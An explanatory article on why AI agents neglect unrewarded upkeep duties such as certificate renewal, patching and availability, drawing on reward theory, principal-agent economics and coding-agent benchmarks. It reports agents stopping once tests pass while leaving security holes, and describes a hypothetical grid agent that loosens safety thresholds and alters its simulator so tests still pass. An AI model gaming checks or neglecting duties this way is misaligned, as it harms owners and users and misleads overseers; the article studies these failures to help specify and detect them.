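# Why AI agents neglect unrewarded upkeep duties, and how to specify those duties

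## What is an upkeep duty, and how does it differ from a prohibition?

AI agents are programs that carry out a task through a series of actions, reading the result of each before choosing the next. Some play games or steer machines. Many now work inside computer systems, where they write code, run commands and operate websites. People normally ask an agent for one main result but also expect things they don't mention, such as that the system will still run next month or that customers can reach it while the agent is working. Agents often don't do the work needed to meet these unstated expectations.

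### Agents, rewards and headline objectives

An agent repeatedly receives an observation (a sensor reading, a screen, the output of a command) and picks an action. The rule it uses to pick actions is its policy. In reinforcement learning, a training process gives the agent a numerical reward for what it does and adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Training often runs in episodes, which are stretches of interaction with a beginning and an end. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* gives plays of a game and trips through a maze as examples.

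Language-model agents fit the same description. The model serves as the policy: it reads a written task and the log of everything that has happened so far, and writes the next action, such as a command to run. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a survey of how developers train such agents, write the reward like this:

$$R(s_t, a_t) = \begin{cases} r_{\text{task}} & \text{on completing the task} \\ r_{\text{sub}}(s_t, a_t) & \text{for a step of progress} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

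Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the action the agent takes. The agent receives reward for finishing the task and possibly for making progress towards it, but for nothing else. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward over the episode, with later rewards counting for slightly less.

An agent's "headline objective" is the result that it is rewarded for or explicitly asked to achieve. The definition includes both because an agent's aim can come from the reward that shaped its policy in training or from its current task, which the owner can assign in writing after training without giving any reward. For example, an agent that runs a web shop might have the headline objective of raising sales.

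### Three duties of a web shop

An upkeep duty is work that the owner needs done to keep a system maintained, defended or available, but that the headline objective does not count. Whether a task is an upkeep duty therefore depends on the agent's assignment. Renewing security certificates is an upkeep duty for the shop agent, but it is the headline objective for an agent set up to renew certificates. It also depends on who else is doing the work. If a reliable script already renews the certificates, the shop agent has no duty to renew them, though it should perhaps check occasionally that the script still runs.

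Renewing website certificates is a good example of maintenance. A certificate is a file that a browser uses to check that it has reached the real site and not an impostor. When the certificate expires, browsers warn visitors away. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) cuts the maximum life of a certificate from 398 days to 47 in stages between March 2026 and March 2029. The limit has been 200 days since March 15, 2026, according to Stanford University's *Certificates limited to 199-day expirations*. Renewal used to be a roughly yearly chore, but under the 47-day limit it will be needed about eight times a year.

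Even a script that renews certificates automatically needs upkeep. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit issuer, still issues 90-day certificates by default but will cut them to 45 days by February 2028 (*Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*). A script that renews every 60 days works today but will be too late after that change. *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* therefore recommends renewing about two thirds of the way through a certificate's life, with an alert if a renewal is missed. None of this affects the shop's sales until the certificate lapses.

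The deadline for defensive upkeep is unknown. Attackers look for flaws in the shop's software, the vendor publishes a patch (a change that corrects the flaw), and somebody has to install it. In their *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Souppaya and Scarfone (2022) point out that an organisation accepts the risk in its software by default. That risk usually rises once a flaw becomes public, because attackers are then more likely to build tools that exploit it. An agent that never installs the patch accepts this growing risk on its owner's behalf, with no entry in its log.

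Availability is the share of time, or of requests, for which a service works as its users need. Suppose the owner tells the agent to move the shop to a new software version. Kubernetes is a system that runs a program as several identical copies across a group of machines, and its *Update a Deployment Without Downtime* describes two ways to update them. The "Recreate" method terminates every existing copy before it starts new ones, so the shop is down in between. A rolling update replaces the copies gradually. By default, at most 25% of the copies may be missing and at most 25% extra may run at any moment. Kubernetes rounds the first figure down and the second up, so a shop with two copies may have none missing and one extra, and a new copy has to be working before an old one is removed. Both methods end at the same version, so a test that checks only the version number passes with either.

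### Breaking a rule by doing nothing

A prohibition forbids an action, whereas an upkeep duty requires one. If the agent stops without having performed the required action, the result is an unfulfilled obligation. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a secret key. Sending the key to an unauthorised outside service is a forbidden action. But an agent may also use the key legitimately and then fail to remove it, which leaves the key exposed even though every action in the log was allowed.

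They also describe a real run in which an agent built on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had to add a "Remember me" function to Rdiffweb, an open-source backup manager. The agent changed the login code and stopped after the tests for the new function passed. It had not written a server-side check to reject expired sessions, so an old session cookie would still let its holder in.

One way to tell an upkeep duty from a prohibition is to ask whether an agent that does nothing would break it. Such an agent keeps every prohibition, but the certificate expires and the flaw stays open. The test has to change when the agent's own work creates the duty, because an idle agent would never have had a key to clean up. The question is then whether the agent could safely stop right after the step that created the duty. The version change is a borderline case. The owner could forbid shutting down every copy at once,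 since that is an act, but a ban would not cover the rest of the job. If the update makes no progress for 600 seconds, Kubernetes by default marks it as stalled, and then somebody has to find out why and perhaps return to the old version.

A supervisor can often recognise a forbidden action when it happens, but to recognise an omission, they have to know what should have happened and by when.

Some of the literature uses confusing terms for prohibitions and duties. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) uses "omission constraint" for a prohibition, a rule that a model must leave something out of its answers, and "commission constraint" for a duty.

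### Reaching a goal and keeping a condition

Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, divides an agent's goals into transient ones, which it can set aside once it has reached them, and invariant ones, which it must maintain continuously and never completes. Parking a car and charging a battery to 80% are transient goals, while avoiding collisions and keeping a bank balance above zero are invariant. Sifakis argues that an agent must pursue both kinds together, because invariant goals produce no progress by themselves and transient goals do not prevent bad outcomes along the way.

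Most headline objectives are transient, meaning they end once achieved. Upkeep duties are often invariant, meaning they have to be met continuously, but some are transient too. Deleting the secret key, for example, is finished once the key is gone. Patching can be described either as a transient task, such as installing one patch, or as the invariant duty of keeping the shop free of known flaws.

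*Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012) distinguishes reactive maintenance goals, which come back into force whenever the condition fails, from proactive ones, which require the agent to avoid situations in which the condition would fail. Its example is a Mars robot that has to keep its fuel above a threshold. Reactive upkeep is fine for the robot if the threshold leaves a margin, since it can refuel after dipping below. It doesn't work for a website's certificate, because visitors see warnings as soon as the certificate expires. Proactive upkeep would be renewing the certificate two thirds of the way through its validity period.

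Invariant duties are also hard to fulfil within a single episode. An agent that works for one afternoon cannot itself keep up a 47-day cycle of certificate renewals. It can only leave behind something that outlasts the run, such as a scheduled job or a message to the owner. An evaluation that checks only the system's state when the agent stops could record a valid certificate without detecting that nobody has arranged for the next one.

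### Neglect, gaming and side effects

Neglect is easy to confuse with reward gaming and damaging side effects. An agent games its reward when it raises its score without delivering the result the score is meant to measure. It causes a damaging side effect when its actions harm something outside the objective. An agent can neglect a duty without doing either. For example, the Rdiffweb agent delivered a working "Remember me" function and broke nothing that already existed.

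However, all three can happen in one episode. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests agents on requirements that users expect but do not state. In one example, a user asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space, but does not say that it should keep active projects and files that have no backup. An agent that deletes the largest old files without checking for backups has neglected a duty, and if one of those files was the only copy, it has also caused a damaging side effect. To extend the example, if the reward measures free space on only one disk, the agent could game it by moving a few large files to a second disk that the user also needs to clear. Preventing both the neglect and the gaming would take a required backup check and a reward that measures both disks, because neither change would fix the other problem.

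Sirdeshmukh and Wetter also mention "specification gaming", a common term for agents that pursue a stated goal in ways that violate what people intended. Read loosely, the term also covers neglect. The narrower sense is more useful here, because an agent that games its reward has found a way to get more of it, whereas an agent may neglect a duty without ever having considered it.

### Four reasons a duty goes undone

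If the shop's certificate has expired, there are at least four possible explanations. The words "notice" and "forget", often used in such explanations, are shorthand for how information affects an agent's actions and don't imply that the agent has or lacks an inner life.

The agent may gain nothing by renewing. In the formula above, a renewal falls under "otherwise" and earns zero, and it takes steps the agent could have used for sales. In some formal models, an optimiser provably sacrifices what its reward omits. People respond to similar incentives. Souppaya and Scarfone report that the business side of an organisation may see patching as a drag on productivity because it needs scheduled downtime and can go wrong. The remedy is to change what training rewards or permits.

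An agent may also neglect a duty because it does not notice that there is anything to do. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 runs in which agents had met some but not all of the unstated requirements, concentrating on cases where the agent could have found the missing information by looking. Agents repeatedly acted on the initial state without exploring further, or switched on the main function but missed settings it depended on. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a test of agents on office software, has a category for a similar error, declaring the task complete without recognising that work remains. To address this, the owner can state the duty in plain words or formal notation, or developers can train the agent to look around first. This reason for neglect may stem from the previous one, since an agent that was never rewarded for looking has had little reason to learn to look.

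An agent can also forget a duty it once knew about, meaning that the instruction is still in its log but no longer affects what it does. *Agent-Diff* has a separate category for a similar failure, in which agents plan a subtask but never attempt it. The evidence for forgetting itself is thin. Gamage gave models eight rules early in a long debugging session and found that compliance with some of them fell. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16. Restating the rules in time restored compliance. But the rules that faded were prohibitions, and the same model kept including a required incident number in every answer. All eight rules concerned formatting, and including a string in every reply is much easier than remembering a renewal that is due once in several weeks. The study therefore shows that early instructions can fade, but not whether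 upkeep duties do. Feng and colleagues found that models reviewing another agent's log miss more unfulfilled obligations when these arose further back, which is suggestive, but reviewing a log is a different task from acting. If forgetting is the cause, reminders, checklists and scheduled jobs should help, and a larger reward is an indirect fix.

Finally, the agent may be unable to do the work. Sifakis separates knowing what needs doing from having the means to do it. According to Let's Encrypt, today's certificate renewal methods require the renewing program to have live access to the owner's infrastructure. Many owners would hesitate to give an agent that access. The agent may also have no patch to install. Souppaya and Scarfone note that a patch may arrive weeks or months after the flaw becomes public, or never, if the vendor has stopped supporting the software. Rewards and reminders don't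 help in these cases. The agent needs access, a substitute measure such as disabling the vulnerable feature, or at least someone to report the problem to.

All four causes look the same to the owner, who sees only an expired certificate. The owner can narrow them down by changing one thing at a time. If the agent renews the certificate when somebody mentions it at the start, it probably had not noticed the duty. If the mention works only when it comes late in the run, the agent more likely forgot. If the agent tries to renew and gets an error message, it needs access. If it has access and a fresh reminder but still spends its steps on sales, the most likely cause is what its training rewarded.

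## Why does a reward-maximising agent skip what its reward leaves out?

### Ten units of effort a day

Suppose a support agent has 10 units of effort to spend each day. Every unit it spends on customers' tickets earns it 1 point of reward. It can also spend units on upkeep, such as installing patches and clearing full disks, but those units earn nothing. If it spends $u$ units on upkeep, the chance of an outage that day is

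$$p(u) = 0.4 \times 2^{-u}$$

so each unit halves the risk. An outage costs the owner 24 points. A unit of ticket work is worth 1 point to the owner too, so the owner's expected value for the day is

$$V(u) = (10 - u) - 24 \times 0.4 \times 2^{-u}$$

| Units on upkeep | Agent's reward | Chance of an outage | Expected loss | Owner's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 40% | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 9 | 20% | 4.8 | 4.2 |
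| 2 | 8 | 10% | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 7 | 5% | 1.2 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 6 | 2.5% | 0.6 | 5.4 |

The agent's reward is highest at $u = 0$, which leaves the owner with 0.4 points a day. The owner would choose $u = 3$, for 5.8 points. Each unit of upkeep displaces one ticket. The first unit cuts the expected loss by 4.8 points, the second by 2.4 and the third by 1.2. A fourth would cut it by only 0.6 points, less than the ticket is worth, so even the best plan leaves a 5% chance of an outage every day.

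This agent has full information about upkeep and can do it, but skips it only because outages don't affect its reward. If an outage reduced the owner's value by 240 points instead of 24, that value would drop to −86 at $u = 0$, and the agent would still choose $u = 0$. If an outage reduced the owner's value by less than 5 points, the first unit of upkeep would save less than 1 point, and the owner would also want the agent to skip it.

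### Why unmentioned attributes fall to their minimum

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a much more general version of this result. They describe the world by a list of attributes, numbers that measure what the owner cares about. Each attribute has a minimum, and the owner's utility $U$ rises with every attribute. A resource limit, $C(s) \le 0$, restricts which states of the world $s$ are possible. $C$ also rises with every attribute, so more of one eventually means less of another.

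The designer gives the agent a proxy, a reward that rises with some of the attributes and does not depend on the rest. The agent then gradually changes the world until the proxy is as high as the resource limit allows. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about how the agent works.

They prove in Theorem 1 that if this process converges, meaning that it settles on one state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. Suppose the agent has settled on a state in which some attribute missing from the proxy is still above its minimum. Every attribute takes up some of the resource limit, so lowering this one slightly would let the agent raise an attribute that the proxy does count. The new state is possible and scores higher, so the agent would not have settled on the old one. In the worked example, an agent with one unit on upkeep can always move it to tickets and earn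 another point.

This proof doesn't use the owner's utility, so the result holds for both vital and trivial duties. But it does assume that the duty competes with the headline objective for some resource. If the support agent runs out of tickets at noon, its reward is the same whether or not it uses the remaining units for upkeep. The proof also assumes thorough optimisation, and a partly trained agent may still put much more than the minimum into upkeep.

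Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content feed whose owner cares about ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement. Suppose those two start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, for a utility of 16. As the agent shifts resources toward the rewarded attributes, utility rises to 20, when all four stand at 5, and then falls. If no attribute can go below zero, the agent ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, for a utility of about 14.1. An owner who looked only at the early results would think the reward was working well. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found an eventual loss of utility whichever two attributes were rewarded.

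### How large the loss can get

Theorem 1 doesn't imply that the outcome is bad. Theorem 2 gives the exact condition under which it can become arbitrarily bad: for every level of utility $c$, the set of states that the resource limit allows and that give the owner at least $c$ is compact. In this setting, compact means that the set includes its boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a result that is either impossible or undesirable.

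When the condition holds, any proxy that omits an attribute can leave the owner below any level $c$, provided the minimum of one omitted attribute is low enough. When the condition fails, there is at least one incomplete proxy for which harm is not guaranteed in this way.

The condition excludes cases where the owner would trade one attribute for another without limit. Suppose utility is $s_1 + s_2$ and the resource limit is $s_1 + s_2 \le 10$. An agent that drives $s_2$ down to minus a million can raise $s_1$ by the same amount, and the owner loses nothing. In most real cases the trade gets worse as it goes on. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe this using an attribute's sensitivity, which is the owner's gain from a small increase in the attribute divided by the resources that increase uses. The condition holds if every attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows,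 given some technical assumptions about how utility and resource use add up.

The low minimum matters just as much for upkeep. The support agent cannot do less than zero upkeep, so the owner's expected loss from outages cannot exceed 9.6 points a day. The loss from an expired certificate is also limited, because the shop loses some days of sales and then somebody renews it. The loss is far larger if an attacker uses an unpatched flaw to destroy the only copy of the customer records. The theorem is therefore a much better reason to worry about unpatched flaws like this one than about outages or expired certificates.

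### Remedies inside the model

The simplest remedy in the paper is to make the agent hold every unmentioned attribute constant, so that any gain on a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain for the owner. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that it is difficult to make an agent leave many unlisted things alone. Upkeep adds a further difficulty because certificates expire and disks fill up by themselves, whereas in their model nothing changes unless the agent acts. Holding such attributes constant takes work, so the remedy would require the agent to carry out many upkeep duties.

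Alternatively, the owner can inspect the world at regular intervals and then keep the proxy, replace it or switch the agent off. If the agent might wreck an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain on the proxy, this guarantees nothing, and the safest choice is to switch the agent off immediately. If the agent is efficient, meaning it gives up unmentioned attributes only in exchange for gains on the proxy, the owner can secure an improvement by rewarding whichever attributes currently have the highest sensitivity and revising that choice before the agent has changed the world too much. In the worked example, an owner who starts from no upkeep would reward upkeep first, because its first unit saves 4.8 points and a ticket brings in 1. After three units, the owner would switch the reward to tickets.

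The two remedies work best together. If the owner keeps replacing the proxy with one made of the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the agent holds all other attributes constant, the process converges to the best state for the owner. This result requires everything that each remedy requires separately, plus some standard assumptions about the shape of $U$ and $C$. The off switch also protects upkeep less than the model implies, because the system still decays while the agent is off.

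A reward complete enough to leave alone may have to contain a vast amount of information about the designer's preferences. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a lower bound on this amount for cases where the reward scores only outcomes and a very capable agent maximises it. The bound is high when safe outcomes are rare and the designer can't know in advance which of them will be attainable. For an agent that maintains a company's software, their rough guess is millions or billions of terabytes. Their main theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. They argue that learning from similar outcomes would not help enough, but they analyse only an extreme case of such learning.

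In their example, a coding agent maintains the software of an electricity grid, and its reward is based on the number of outages and on periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass, which makes a catastrophic blackout more likely. This is reward gaming rather than mere neglect, but it shows that adding outages to the reward does not solve the problem. Marklund and colleagues accept that a designer can patch any failure once it has been identified, but they claim that nobody can list all the failures in advance. This is hardly an argument against trying to list the main duties of a support agent, which is a much smaller job than writing a safe reward for a superintelligence. Marklund and colleagues also prove that even a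 reward with very little information can improve on the starting point if the designer limits how hard the agent optimises it.

### Paying less for the work you can measure

Economists studied the same problem in human workers decades earlier. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. Factory workers paid by the piece may abuse or neglect their machines. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores may drill the tested skills and stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

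In the model, the worker chooses effort $t_1$ on a measured task and $t_2$ on an unmeasured one, at a personal cost $C(t_1, t_2)$. (This $C$ is the worker's cost and has nothing to do with the resource limit above.) The employer pays a fixed wage plus a rate $\alpha_1$ for each unit of measured performance. If the measurement is exact and the worker puts some effort into both tasks, the best rate is

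$$\alpha_1 = B_1 - B_2 \, \frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are what the employer gains from slightly more effort on each task. The fraction is the amount of unmeasured effort that each extra unit of measured effort displaces, and it depends on how effort on one task changes the cost of effort on the other. Suppose an extra unit of effort is worth 1 point on output and 1.2 points on care of the machines, and each unit of effort on output displaces half a unit of care. The best rate for output is then $1 - 0.5 \times 1.2 = 0.4$ points, less than the 1 point it is worth. The best rate is even lower if the measurement is noisy and the worker dislikes risk.

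An employer can encourage a task by rewarding it or by rewarding competing tasks less. When nobody can measure how well workers care for machines, the employer can only reward the competing tasks less.

In the case closest to the worked example, the worker minds how much they work in total but not how they divide that work, so any commission on the measured part leads them to do only the measured part. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people willingly do a certain amount of work for a flat wage, and that the job is worthless if the unmeasured part gets no attention. They prove that the employer then does best to pay no commission, even if the worker is indifferent to risk. If the support agent were a person who would happily work 10 units a day for a salary, the owner could ask for 7 units of tickets and 3 of upkeep. With a commission on tickets, that person would again do no upkeep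 ($u = 0$).

They extend the argument to the upkeep of assets. An employee who uses the firm's equipment should get a fixed wage, because a bonus for output would draw effort away from maintenance. A contractor who owns the equipment bears the loss when it wears out, so the firm can safely offer strong incentives to produce. Fast food fits this pattern. Franchisees who owned their restaurants paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept the rest, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit incentive based on sales or profit.

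In his 2016 Nobel lecture in economics, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström concluded that strong financial incentives inside firms can be "very dysfunctional". He gave the example of Wells Fargo, a US bank where powerful bonuses led some managers to sell phony accounts. According to MIT's Sloan business school, he has also mentioned the Gulf oil spill, where excessive incentives for output may have led to compromises on safety. These cases illustrate the theory but don't test it, since many other things can go wrong in a bank or on an oil rig.

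Employers can also divide the work differently. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that it is best to make one worker responsible for each task, and to put easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. For the support agent, this would mean giving upkeep to a second agent that gets no reward for tickets. The owner would still need a way to tell whether that agent does its work.

### Where an AI agent differs from an employee

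The flat wage is the part of this theory that applies least well to AI agents. A salaried mechanic already has a willingness to work and some idea of what good work is, but an agent that starts reinforcement learning with a random policy has neither, and it learns nothing if its reward is the same whatever it does. Lowering the ticket reward doesn't help either. At half a point per ticket, the support agent still maximises its reward at $u = 0$, because it has no other motive to compete with the smaller reward.

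A standard reward-maximising agent also has no private aversion to effort or risk. This matters less, because the agent's limited number of steps is enough for one task to crowd out another. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that their results don't depend on risk aversion.

A language model is between the mechanic and the random policy, because it has learned from human text and earlier training before anyone rewards it for tickets. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, allow for this when they apply the multitask model to AI. A number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 measures how far the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour, and the remaining $1 - \lambda$ is the weight of the owner's goals as the agent has absorbed them. They prove that for any $\lambda$ above zero, the agent never puts more than the best amount of effort into qualities the evaluation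 ignores, and under mild conditions it puts in less.

How much less depends heavily on $\lambda$. Applied to the worked example, the agent now maximises

$$(10 - u) - (1 - \lambda) \times 9.6 \times 2^{-u}$$

At $\lambda = 0.5$ the agent chooses $u = 2$, which gives the owner 5.6 points out of a possible 5.8. It stops all upkeep once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.79, so at $\lambda = 0.9$ it chooses $u = 0$ and the owner is back at 0.4. Some neglect may be inevitable in this model, but an agent that has adopted a fair share of its owner's goals neglects little. Wang and Huang propose to estimate $\lambda$ by comparing an agent's behaviour with and without evaluation, and leave the experiments to future work.

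An employer can rarely observe exactly how a performance measure responds to each kind of effort, but a developer can often compute this for a reward model. The developer can then compare each quality's weight in the reward with its value to the owner, and predict before deployment which qualities will suffer. This works only for qualities that somebody has thought of.

Neglect is milder when rewarded work also produces some of the unrewarded kind, for instance when a ticket about a slow page leads the agent to repair a failing disk. But Wang and Huang argue that the problem grows as agents get more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need their own check. If every pair interacts, 10 tools need 55 checks (10 for the tools and 45 for the pairs), and 20 tools need 210. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast, the share of checks it covers falls towards zero. This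 count gives every interaction equal weight, though, and an owner who covers the few that can cause an outage may be quite safe with low coverage.

### Contracts with gaps

Economists and lawyers hold that complete contracts are usually impossible, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives matching reasons why rewards are incomplete. Neither people who draft contracts nor people who design rewards can foresee every circumstance, and working out and writing down further terms takes time. Just as courts can't enforce terms about things that nobody can verify, designers can't implement a reward for something that no known method can teach. Sometimes both groups leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that errors in rewards are routine and largely unavoidable.

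Human contracts leave things out but still work, because law and custom fill the gaps. In an example from earlier work on AI safety, a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. When somebody places a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the reward depends only on boxes. A person paid per box would walk around the vase. Their contract contains an implied term against breaking things, and a carrier who ignores it may have to pay for the vase, lose the job or feel ashamed. Upkeep duties can be implied in the same way. A person hired to run a web shop would expect trouble after letting its certificate expire, even if the contract didn't mention certificates.

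Today's language models have learned much more about vases and certificates than the robot in the example, because they were trained on what people write about them. But people follow an implied term both because they know it and because they face consequences for breaking it. A reward that counts only tickets includes no penalty for breaking one.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also discuss the economists' idea of selling the firm to the agent, who then keeps all the profit and bears all the losses. For an AI system, the full equivalent is a reward equal to the owner's true utility, which nobody can write down. A partial version is feasible. They suggest that a photo-tagging system on a social network might also earn reward for the network's size or advertising revenue. A support agent could similarly earn a share of the shop's revenue, which falls during an outage. But revenue depends on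 many things besides the agent, so it is a noisy signal of upkeep.

### Damage that arrives late

In the worked example, the outage happens on the same day as the neglect. The benefits of many real duties come much later, which weakens the incentive to perform them even if the owner has corrected the reward to deduct 24 points for an outage.

Training usually gives later rewards less weight. With a discount factor $\gamma$ per day, a point that arrives in $d$ days counts as $\gamma^d$ points now. Suppose $\gamma = 0.95$, and the agent can either complete a ticket worth 1 point or do one unit of upkeep that prevents an otherwise certain outage, which would lose 24 points. If the outage would come in 60 days, the loss counts as $24 \times 0.95^{60} \approx 1.1$ points today, so the agent does the upkeep. If it would come in 90 days, the loss counts as 0.24 points, so the agent takes the ticket.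 The break-even point is about 62 days. An owner who cares equally about both dates would count either outage as a 24-point loss. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the loss in 90 days would still count as 9.7 points, and the agent would do the upkeep.

The designer may also discount rewards per step rather than per day. A discount factor of 0.99 per step looks mild, but for an agent that takes 100 steps a day, it compounds to about 0.37 per day. A 24-point loss more than about three days away then counts for less than one ticket.

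Discounting makes an agent postpone a duty with a known deadline, but not skip it. An agent that can renew a certificate on any of the next 60 days gains by waiting, since a ticket given up later counts for less than one given up now. On the last day it renews, because losing nearly 24 points tomorrow is worse than giving up one ticket today. Waiting that long is risky, since the renewal might fail. The agent does skip work that has to happen now to prevent damage much later, such as taking a backup that somebody will need in three months.

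The end of the episode is a sharper cut-off than discounting. If training episodes last 30 days, damage on day 60 doesn't reduce the agent's reward, whatever the discount factor. Many coding agents train on episodes that end when they hand in their work, so nothing that happens to the software afterwards affects their reward.

Holmström derives in theory that pay should depend on information that arrives late whenever that information is valuable, and argues that executives should have to hold their stock options for longer. A designer can likewise keep the system running after the agent stops, and only then compute the reward. This is easier with software than with executives, because a test environment can move its clock forward 60 days and check whether the certificate is still valid. But such a test can reveal only the kinds of damage that the environment simulates.

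### When neglect does not pay

An agent needs no special reward for a duty if neglecting it stops the agent from earning reward. For example, a delivery robot that lets its battery go flat can't make any more deliveries. The proof of Theorem 1 doesn't apply here because lowering the battery's charge takes resources away from the rewarded work instead of freeing them up.

The support agent can show how far this goes. Suppose its reward counts only tickets again, but an outage ends its run at the close of the day. With one day left, it spends nothing on upkeep, because it has no future earnings to protect. Working backwards from there, the best plan for a run of five days is

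| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units on upkeep | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 or 2 | 0 |

For two days, the agent does as much upkeep as the owner wants, even though it gets no reward for it. Then it does less and less, and on the last day it leaves the owner with a 40% chance of an outage. The agent can also do too much upkeep. If the run has no fixed end and the discount factor is 0.95 a day, it spends 4 units on upkeep every day, one more than the best choice in the original example.

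*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an AI agent that divides a fixed amount of computing capacity between useful work and a score its owner doesn't care about, such as passing a test without solving the problem. The agent also values the firm's profit, for example because revenue pays for its computing. This limits how far it neglects useful work, because each extra unit of that work is worth more as it gets scarcer. But the risk of a large future loss weakens this restraint. If there is a 50% chance of a disaster that destroys 40% of income, the agent expects to keep only 80% of the profit from its useful work, but it keeps all the credit for a test it passes today. Pinter therefore finds that a higher risk of disaster can push the agent further towards the score. The paper contains no data on real agents, and Pinter chose its parameter values by asking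 frontier language models for plausible figures.

Termination distorts choices in another way when the agent can run out of budget. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose rewards add to or subtract from a budget, and who must stop when it reaches zero. When its budget is low, such an agent tends to play safe to survive if it has a long time left, but it takes large risks if it has little time left, because it can't lose more than it has.

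In the paper's example, the budget is a user's remaining patience. An assistant can ask a vague question, which reliably earns 1 point, or give one of two answers. A moderate answer has a 90% chance of earning 10 points and otherwise loses 20. An extremely detailed answer has a 95% chance of earning 10 points and otherwise loses 100. The moderate answer is best on average, at 7 points against 4.5 for the detailed one. But if the budget is 10 and one round remains, the assistant can lose at most 10 points with either answer. Its own average is then 8 points for the moderate answer and 9 for the detailed one, so it picks the detailed answer, even though the user could lose 100 points.

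Raising that loss from 100 to 1,000 points would change nothing for an agent with a budget of 10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that the designer has to make a safe alternative more attractive instead. In this case, that means raising the reward for the vague question from 1 point to more than 9. If every available action carries some risk of the bad outcome, the researchers can't guarantee that any change to the rewards will prevent it.

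## How often do today's coding agents leave out work that no test checks?

The theory predicts that agents will neglect work that takes effort if the reward leaves it out. Coding agents are good for checking this prediction because developers often train and grade them with functional tests, which run the new code and check that it does what the task asked. Researchers can take code that passes those tests and see whether it leaves out necessary work that the tests didn't cover.

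The share of passing runs with something missing or wrong ranges from 7.6% on one set of tasks to all four runs in a small review. Much of this spread probably comes from the choice of tasks, since several research groups deliberately picked tasks where agents or people make mistakes.

### Working code with security holes

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built SusVibes, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing agents). They searched open-source projects for changes that fixed a security flaw in a feature. For each of 186 such changes, they went back to the version before the fix, deleted the feature and asked an agent to write it again. They told the agent what the feature should do but gave no advice on how to make it secure. They then ran one set of tests to see whether the feature worked and another to see whether the flaw had returned.

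Of the twelve combinations of model and agent program tested, Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent was the best at writing working code, solving 57.0% of the tasks. But its code was both working and secure on only 11.8% of the tasks, so 79.3% of its working solutions had a security hole. No combination produced working and secure code on more than 12.9% of the tasks.

One task was to write the function that checks passwords in Django, a widely used web framework. If an account has no usable password, a secure version runs a dummy check so every login attempt takes about the same time. The agent's version returned immediately in that case. Logins worked, but an attacker could find out which usernames exist by comparing response times.

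These figures show that an owner who accepts code because it passes the functional tests can't assume that it is secure. They don't measure how often agents write insecure code in ordinary work, because all 186 tasks in SusVibes are features that a human programmer once wrote insecurely.

Models that solved more tasks didn't reliably write more secure code. With the agent program SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro solved 37.1% of the tasks, twice as many as the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. But on the tasks that every model solved, an average of 21.4% of Gemini 3 Pro's solutions were secure across the three agent programs, compared with 30.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

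### Missing steps and forbidden ones

In October 2026, Feng and colleagues reported results on SusVibes for two newer models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3. They looked only at runs that had passed the functional tests. For each of these that failed the security tests, they used another model, GPT-5.6-Sol, to classify the agent's failure from the log as a forbidden action, an unfulfilled obligation, or both.

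| Share of runs that passed the functional tests | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Failed the security tests | 75.82% | 80.77% |
| Contained a forbidden action | 33.52% | 30.00% |
| Contained an unfulfilled obligation | 45.60% | 56.92% |

The overall failure rates are close to Claude 4 Sonnet's 79.3% a year earlier, but the runs are not strictly comparable because each model passed the functional tests on a different set of tasks.

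By these labels, omissions are more common than forbidden actions. A supervisor who caught every forbidden action and nothing else would miss 63% of GLM-5.3's insecure runs and 56% of DeepSeek's.

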